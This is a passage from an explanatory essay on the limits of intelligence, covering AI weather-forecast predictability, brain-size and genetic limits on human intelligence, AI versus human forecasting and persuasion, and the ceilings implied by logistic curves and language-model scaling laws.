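A more basic objection is that AI weather models may lack the process that sets the limit. Selz and Craig tested six of them with tiny initial errors, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, including Pangu-Weather, small errors grew so slowly that forecasts seemed to have no limit. Others, including GraphCast, showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise in the computer. In two models the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on another type of processor.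 They trust the physics-based models more on this question.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leaves out small and fast motions. They trained twelve networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. A network trained only on the large variables, sampled at long intervals, did not reproduce the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were about seven times as accurate as those of a network trained on the full data. Its large-scale errors grew about eight times more slowly than those in the true system. The networks trained on incomplete data could also run the weather backwards for some time, which is practically impossible with the real equations.

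Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version gave them for only 2.0 days, but its error growth was closer to the butterfly effect. It also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add errors, so the experiment with the simplified atmosphere is better evidence of the cause.

GraphCast learned from similarly incomplete data, so errors would be expected to grow slowly in it whether or not the real atmosphere is predictable for a month. Vonich and Hakim prefer the explanation that small-scale errors affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case an AI model can be accurate without representing them. Researchers could test this by running the tuned states in a detailed physics-based model, or by finding equally good states from past observations alone. Until one of these tests succeeds,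 two weeks remains the better-supported estimate for day-to-day weather, though it comes from models and is not a proven bound.

### What these estimates have in common

AI weather models now rival the best physics-based forecasts after learning from about 40 years of data, although an earlier estimate held that a forecaster relying only on past data would need about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the estimate assumed the forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns and can apply what they learn in one region to another.

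The low estimate for chess had a similar weakness, since it relied on an imperfect program. An estimate based on one method or judge can be far too low, because a better system may not have the same limitations. Schaeffer's result for checkers doesn't have this problem because it covers every possible strategy, but such a proof requires fixed rules and a game small enough to search.

Where an estimate holds, it can be useful for that particular task. If the ceiling for daily weather forecasts is about 15 days and the present level is about 10, even a superintelligence could add only about 5 days. A weather service can use that figure to judge roughly what better instruments and models could be worth. The figure doesn't set a comparable limit on protecting a city from storms, because a planner can strengthen the flood defences without knowing when the next storm will come.

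## How far human intelligence could rise

Smale asked about the limits of human intelligence as well as artificial intelligence. Studies of the brain's anatomy suggest that human intelligence could improve modestly, whereas a simple genetic calculation suggests that it could improve enormously.

### What limits a brain

According to *From fossils to mind*, the average brain grew from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis*, an early human species, to about 1,350 in people today. An adult's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its energy, and an infant's brain uses about 60 per cent.

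In *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) take these figures as a sign that energy limits the brain's size. Energy also limits the brain's activity. A neuron in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has only enough energy to send, on average, less than one signal a second. The brain would use energy most efficiently with only 1 to 16 per cent of its neurons active at any moment.

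Food limits brain size less now than it did for early humans. A second brain running at 20 watts would need about 410 extra kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a sandwich. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) suggests that energy and heat alone are unlikely to limit the brain until it is at least ten times its present size. The heart and blood vessels could evolve to deliver more blood, which also carries heat away.

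Wiring sets a tighter limit. Signals travel faster along thicker nerve fibres. In fibres with a fatty insulating layer called myelin, speed rises in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes twice the diameter and four times the volume. In bare fibres, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the volume. *The brain timewise* puts the delay between the two halves of the human brain at 3 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the fibre. Thickening every fibre would shorten the delays but make the brain far too big for birth. Only a small fraction of the fibres in large brains are thickened.

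Thinner fibres would save space, but they are slower and noisier. A fibre carries current through molecular pores that open and close at random, and a thinner fibre has fewer pores, which makes its signal less reliable. Laughlin and Sejnowski put the minimum workable diameter at about 0.1 micrometres, and fibres in the mouse cortex already average 0.3. Greater precision also takes much more energy, because a neuron needs four times as many pores, and four times the current, to double its signal-to-noise ratio.

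Delays also limit how many neurons can work closely together. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculates the largest network in which every neuron could connect directly to every other with delays of only about a millisecond. That network is about the size of a cortical column, a small cluster of neighbouring neurons.

A larger brain therefore needs long-distance connections, and their number can grow much faster than the number of parts. Ten regions that all send fibres to one another need 90 links, and twenty need 380. Real brains need less wiring because they connect mostly neighbours. Even so, the volume of white matter (the long-distance fibres) grows roughly as the 4/3 power of the volume of grey matter, where most of the processing happens. Doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.5.

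Hofman extrapolated such trends from monkeys and apes to larger brains. White matter takes up 9 per cent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 per cent of a person's, and it would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain. In his model, processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, between two and three times the size of today's human brain. Beyond that, the cortex and its wiring would leave less and less room for the deeper parts of the brain, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres they would leave none.

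Hofman also cites a separate model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, in which the human brain is 20 to 30 per cent below the maximum processing ability for a brain of its kind. A brain at that maximum would be about twice as large as ours and process about 25 to 43 per cent more. Hofman concludes that people have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence.

That conclusion is stronger than the models justify. Both assume that the brain keeps its present design, and Hofman accepts that new structures could evolve. His peak is the brain size at which the deeper parts reach their greatest volume, and that volume is only an indirect measure of capacity. No one knows how much more intelligent a person would be with 40 per cent more processing.

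Hofman argues that the adult brain could grow larger without a radical change in how it develops before and just after birth, so the mother's pelvis is a less serious obstacle than it seems.

### Why evolution has not made people cleverer

If a better brain is possible, one explanation for why people don't already have one is that natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and greater mental ability can have drawbacks.

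Some trade-offs arise within a single task. People who give up on a problem too early fail to solve it, but persisting too long takes time away from other problems. Performance rises with persistence up to a point and then falls. This may be why drugs that improve concentration often do little for people who already concentrate well. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs.

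Improving one ability can also weaken another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression and saw a face as a constantly shifting pattern. One case proves little, but it illustrates how forgetting details can help a person see what matters.

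The general argument is that once selection has balanced two traits, strengthening one further must do more harm to the other than it does good. Otherwise, selection would already have strengthened it. This makes an improvement with no drawback unlikely, but it doesn't set a maximum. The balance depends on how many descendants people left under past conditions, when needing an extra 410 kilocalories a day might have meant starvation. Someone with plenty of food who wants to do mathematics might accept a change that selection would have eliminated.

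### Ten bits a second

A larger brain might not help if something else limits thought. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this rate amounts to choosing among about 1,000 possible strings of letters every second.

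Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other activities:

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did so in about 5.5 seconds. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that movement is not much slower than perception and so is not the main limit on speed. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that a brain implant would not let a healthy person communicate much faster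 than by speaking.

The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The brain discards nearly all of this information, and nobody knows why so little remains. Zheng and Meister point out that people seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, so someone who could examine many at once would have a great advantage.

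The figure of 10 is loose, since the rates in the table differ by a factor of ten. A more serious objection is that it leaves out whatever the brain does without conscious attention. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister did consider unconscious learning, citing kittens whose brains adapted to surroundings painted with vertical stripes. They calculate that learning the new range of angles took only about 2 bits. But that covers one simple kind of learning and doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point about controlling a body.

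The rate also depends on what the researcher counts as a different outcome. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, gives the example of a typist who presses the same key slightly harder. The extra force doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the rate, although the brain still has to control the finger.

For the same reason, the rate can't measure intelligence. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves conveys at most about 5 bits. If a beginner and a world champion each take a minute to move, both produce less than 0.1 bits a second. The champion's move is far better because of the thinking behind it, which the rate doesn't measure.

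The estimate is more useful as a limit on how much a person can consciously learn. At 10 bits a second, someone who studied for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain can store at most 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times as much. If the real capacity is anywhere near that, time limits how much a person can learn far more than storage does.

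### The genetic argument

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued for a much higher limit in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014). Thousands of genetic variants each affect cognitive ability slightly, and their effects mostly seem to add up. Everyone carries a mixture of favourable and unfavourable versions, but Hsu estimated that a person with every favourable version might be about 100 standard deviations above the average.

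A simplified example shows where such a large number comes from. Suppose 10,000 variants have equal effects, and the favourable and unfavourable versions of each are equally common. Everyone inherits two copies of each, so a genome is like 20,000 tosses of a fair coin. The average person has 10,000 favourable copies, and the standard deviation is half the square root of the number of tosses, or about 70.7. A genome with all 20,000 favourable copies would be 10,000 copies above the mean, or about 141 standard deviations (10,000/70.7).

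The probability of such a genome arising by chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>6,020</sup>. If 100 billion people have ever lived, the best genome among them would be only about 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. It would have about 10,470 favourable copies, or 52 per cent of the total, so nearly all the possible improvement over the average genome would still be unrealised.

The estimate depends on how common the favourable version of each variant already is. The perfect genome would be only 47 standard deviations above the mean if that version made up 90 per cent of copies, but 424 if it made up 10 per cent.

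None of these numbers is a forecast. In the toy case, everyone who has ever lived has between about 48 and 52 per cent favourable copies, so geneticists can test only within that range whether the effects add up. Effects that add up there may not do so beyond it, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. For example, if some variants raise ability by making the brain slightly larger, the effects of a few might add up, but thousands together could push the brain past the size at which wiring and delays cancel the benefit.

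Animal breeding provides the best evidence that combining many small genetic effects can move a trait far outside its old range. At eight weeks, meat chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as those of a 1957 breed on the same feed. But fast-growing chickens are prone to leg and heart problems. Genetic variants that affect the brain may likewise have other effects, and a genome chosen only for test scores could produce someone who was ill or could not survive.

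The IQ scale also can't measure a gain this large. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, 141 genetic standard deviations would correspond to about 1,500 IQ points. IQ is a rank within a population, so such a score has no meaning, and Hsu himself doubted that scores in this range mean anything.

Assembling the genome would also require knowing which variants to choose. Geneticists try to predict a trait by adding up the estimated effects of a person's variants. *Polygenic Prediction of Educational Attainment Within and Between Families* (Okbay and colleagues, 2022) describes a predictor that accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in years of schooling, which is related to cognitive ability but not the same. Some of its predictive power reflects upbringing, because parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide a home that encourages study.

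Comparisons within families help to separate the two, since chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits. When Okbay and colleagues took the parents' genes into account, the predictor's association with schooling fell by about half. The share of variation it explains depends on the square of that association, so that share would fall to about a quarter of its earlier value, or 3 to 4 per cent. Howe and colleagues (2022) compared siblings in *Within-Sibship Genome-Wide Association Analyses* and found that the estimated effects of variants on cognitive ability also shrink within families. Larger studies can improve the predictors, but they can't test combinations of variants that no living person has.

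The genetic argument does support the weaker conclusion that the most able person yet born is probably not the most able possible, because people have carried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of existing variants. This is compatible with the anatomical evidence, because a better combination could still face the same limits on wiring and size.

### From people to machines

Even an exact limit on human intelligence would not apply to machines. A machine doesn't have to suit a body, and signals travel about a million times faster in a wire than in the fastest nerve fibres. Chips and brains do involve some of the same trade-offs. Laughlin and Sejnowski note, for example, that wiring takes up to 90 per cent of a chip and 40 to 60 per cent of the brain. But the resulting limits for machines depend on the properties of chips rather than neurons.

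Some limits, such as the limit on predicting chaotic systems, apply to both human and artificial intelligence. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that these limits exist but points out that people are not necessarily close to them.

The narrow range of human ability might suggest that human intelligence has little room to rise. Exceptional people have brains that are about the same size as everyone else's and use about the same power. After years of practice, memory champions take in information at rates within a factor of two of an expert typist's.

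A narrow range can have other causes, though. Nearly all adults play noughts and crosses equally well because it's impossible to play any better, but sprinters finish close together because they all run on human legs, and a car can easily overtake them. In some professions the range is narrow because people have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Sotala cites James Shanteau's finding that chess masters and accountants develop expertise, whereas stockbrokers and clinical psychologists generally don't. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to the quality of feedback. Better feedback could raise performance in those fields without any change to the brain.

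To tell these cases apart, researchers need either a proof of the ceiling, as in checkers, or a system with a different design, such as the chess programs that overtook the best human players.

The range of human ability suggests that a brain may not need to be much larger or use much more energy to achieve much more. The person who proves a famous theorem and the student who can't follow the proof have brains of the same basic design. Training and years of work explain part of the difference in what they can do, so we can't use that difference to calculate how much a given improvement in the brain would achieve.

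## Whether people are already near the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion

Greater intelligence would help little with tasks that people already do about as well as possible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that many important tasks are like this. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform society over decades.

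### The argument and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from four premises:

1. What matters about AI is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Intelligence is too poorly defined to compare on a single scale.
2. People have become powerful through knowledge and tools, while their biology has barely changed. AI is one more tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.
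3. Speed is an important human limitation, and it explains why machines win at chess. But most real tasks don't require rapid calculation. For the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools.
4. Many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and people are already close to that limit.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are compatible with AI's capabilities increasing indefinitely, which the paper also predicts.

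Only the fourth premise is about a ceiling. The second would hold no matter how good AI became, because a person with access to an AI can copy its answer and do as well. The predictions avoid this problem because they are about people who have only simple tools.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They accept that some error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should be at the human level. They argue that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so it would be a coincidence if humans had reached the limit.

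They also point to the history of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it systematically around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters", a small group who consistently did better than others. Teams and better ways of combining forecasts then improved on individuals. Anyone who took the best forecasters of the day as the limit would have wrongly chosen professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010.

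This history shows that earlier forecasters were below the ceiling, but it doesn't show how far below it today's forecasters are. Alexander and his colleagues concede that the room left for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much". On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as stating a worldview, and they don't estimate the irreducible error in forecasting or persuasion. The argument has changed little since. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, overlaps heavily with Alexander's, as its author acknowledges.

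### What makes an error irreducible

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3 × 0.7<sup>2</sup>), while one who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22.

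In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error that a better forecaster could remove. In this example the first is 21 times as large as the second, so even a perfect forecaster would barely improve the score. But researchers see only the outcomes, so they usually can't tell how much of a real forecaster's error comes from each term.

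The true probability also depends on what the forecaster can find out. If a reliable private poll raises the candidate's chance to 95 per cent, the expected score for someone who has seen it falls to about 0.05, so the error of 0.21 was irreducible only for people without the poll.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The same difficulty affects the best-known attempt to measure how predictable people's lives are. In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families from a study that had followed a child in each family from birth. The data included nearly 13,000 variables, collected up to the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether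 the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

Salganik and colleagues tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld, and scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average. The most complex methods did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

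The 160 teams used different methods but the same data, so their similarly poor results may reflect the limits of that data rather than a ceiling on prediction. To look for the causes, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). Their framework separates several sources of error. Some important events happen after the data are collected, such as the death of a parent when the child is 12. The survey may never have asked about other influences, such as a neighbour who helps with homework, or may have measured them imprecisely. The last source is learning error, which arises when a method has too few examples to find the right pattern. The teams could learn from only about half the families, so they had roughly six times as many variables as families.

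Better reasoning over the same data can reduce only the learning error. Better surveys could reduce the errors from missing and imprecise information, but no survey can record an event that hasn't happened yet. The low scores therefore suggest a low ceiling for predictions from this survey, but someone who could talk to the family and its neighbours might do better. Lundberg and colleagues still expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

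### Machines against the best forecasters

Forecasting tournaments compare AI with people directly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run several contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Each team combines its members' forecasts, usually by taking the median. The AI systems cannot see the professionals' answers.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
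|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The scores are logarithmic. If the professionals give the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a probability of 70 per cent, a score of −20 corresponds to about 57 per cent from the bots, and −0.26 to about 69.8 per cent. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, human professionals still took the top four places.

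AI has done better in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that a bot won the cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other bots came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, while the contest was still running, but it compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head competitions. The cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead.

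A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In preliminary rankings, seventeen submissions placed above the superforecasters on questions about data series such as share prices. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which more often require judgement about unusual events.

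But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also warns that its own estimate grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

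Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting or mostly copying the market. ForecastBench gives them the current market price, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the prices they had been given. No entry, from AI systems or superforecasters, reliably beat the price once the analysis allowed for the number of entries tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

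### How much better a forecaster could be

The prediction about forecasting has held up so far, since AI has roughly matched trained teams without clearly beating them. But they could perform similarly because both are near the ceiling or because both are about equally far below it.

If the professionals give the actual outcome a probability of 70 per cent on a typical question, someone who knew the future would score about 36 points better on Metaculus's scale. A real forecaster can't gain all of those points, because some events are unpredictable from anything a forecaster could learn in advance, just as the weather is beyond about two weeks. Nobody knows how many a real forecaster could gain.

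There are signs that forecasters still have room to improve. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus found that the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team can outperform its best member only if that member is below the ceiling, although differences this small could be luck. People also differ widely in forecasting skill. The Hindustan Times describes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

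Bots also have faults that seem fixable. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that bots can't read some web pages that people can and sometimes misapply probability. Their main advantage is research. For one cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Such research reduces errors caused by missing information, so a machine could pass the level that is practical for people without reasoning any better.

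Profits provide another clue. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Unless he was extremely lucky, he must have found many prices that were wrong or slow to change. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with so many traders, the top returns would look impressive even if luck played a large part.

The room for improvement may also differ between kinds of question. Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen. A government more often needs a conditional forecast, such as how a new policy would change the crime rate. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the AI systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. Parity on short-term, yes-or-no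 questions is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling for the forecasts that matter most to a decision.

### Whether AI persuades better than experts

The evidence on persuasion is clearer, because AI has beaten trained people by a wide margin. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

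| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | about 12.9 |

The expert debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual's estimated persuasive effect exceeded the AI average.

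The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

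This result counts against the third premise, that speed rarely matters outside games. But it gives the near-ceiling view some support, because at equal speed the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared person. People with simple tools might close part of the gap, since the experiments did not allow copying and pasting, which may have slowed human persuaders who could otherwise have pasted in prepared answers.

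In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

None of this directly tests the prediction about persuasion, which concerned acts against a person's own interests. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and they often give small sums to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier AI test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. A fair test would involve something people have strong reasons to refuse, such as handing over their savings, and researchers could hardly run it ethically.

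The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

Comparing the fast and slow versions allows a rough guess at how much more persuasive AI could become. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. If that rate continued, doubling the number of claims again would add another 2.6. But an ordinary reader already needs more than a minute to read a 294-word reply, so reading speed would soon become the limit. An AI could still gain by choosing better arguments or by talking to the same person many times, and neither method has a known ceiling.

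## Whether past progress reveals a ceiling

For most abilities, nobody has proved where the ceiling is, as researchers have for checkers. Growth should slow as an ability approaches its limit, so past progress can help locate the ceiling, but rarely before much of the possible improvement has been made.

### Why early growth hides the ceiling

The standard model of growth towards a fixed ceiling is the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off. It follows the equation

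d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*)

where *A* is the present level, *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. The term in brackets acts as a brake. When *A* is 1 per cent of *K*, the term equals 0.99, so growth is only 1 per cent slower than an exponential. When *A* reaches half of *K*, growth is half as fast as an exponential's would be from the same level. This is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper.

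If ability is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the whole record so far lies within about 1 per cent of a pure exponential. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the growth rate would be 0.999 of its unconstrained value instead of 0.99. Telling the two ceilings apart would require measuring the growth rate to within less than 1 per cent, and measurements of AI are far less precise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the time horizons METR measures double about every 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, so the growth rate is uncertain by about a fifth in either direction.

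Once a ceiling starts to slow growth, the slowdown quickly becomes large. A logistic curve rises from 1 per cent to half of its ceiling in fewer than seven of its early doubling times, or a little over two years at METR's rate. By then, an exponential forecast made at the 1 per cent point would be about double the actual value.

Real growth may give even less warning. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it is halfway to its ceiling and then slows. Even unlimited perfect measurements from the first half would not reveal the ceiling. The paper also simulates two epidemics that differ in people's immunity and in how long the infection takes to become contagious. Their case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

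### How well a fitted curve recovers the ceiling

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker measured how much data an analyst needs to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve. They simulated data from known S-curves, added errors, and fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to the results. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports that the estimated ceiling will be less than 20 per cent off, with 90 per cent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence as 95 per cent.

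This is a good result for an analyst whose data already cover half the curve. But by then the level can only double once more, so the estimate comes after most of the growth. The analyst also can't be sure the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling.

Sandberg and colleagues tried a slightly harder case, with five noisy measurements, all taken before the inflection point. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate over 500 trials was 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average improved to 1.04, although any single estimate was much less certain than the average.

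Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis warns that the curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, whatever the program. He compensates by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues note that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the present level, whatever that level is, and suggest treating such an estimate as a rough lower bound.

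Forecasters have made this mistake repeatedly. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has kept rising. In July 2020 researchers used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

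### The floor in scaling laws

Machine learning has one curve that is unusually regular and comes with plenty of data. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and its average error falls smoothly as developers make the model larger and train it on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

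*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

- *L* is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the results. (This *A* is unrelated to the one in the logistic equation.)
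- *E* is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a graph in the original paper, refitted the formula, and got 1.82.

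That small difference has a large effect on the estimated headroom. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built using their results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss is about 0.25 above the floor by their formula and about 0.16 above it by the refitted one. Reanalyzing the same experiments thus cut the estimated room for improvement by more than a third.

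Both values are historical estimates for the model designs of 2022, one collection of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. Fitting to other text gives a different *E*, so no single current figure replaces them. The floor also lies beyond every model trained so far. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

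Even an exact value of *E* would not be a ceiling on ability. Much of the remaining error comes from text that no reasoner could predict, such as a stranger's telephone number. The loss also gives every token equal weight, however important it is. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a problem depends on getting one token right. A model that raises its probability for that token from 1 per cent to 99 per cent goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, but its average loss on the solution falls by less than 0.005.

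Predicting people is also a different task from outperforming them. A program that predicts amateurs' chess moves will always make some errors, because amateurs don't play consistently, but a program trained to win can beat all of them. Similarly, the floor on text prediction error doesn't limit how good a model can become when developers train it on answers that a program can check.

### When the test runs out

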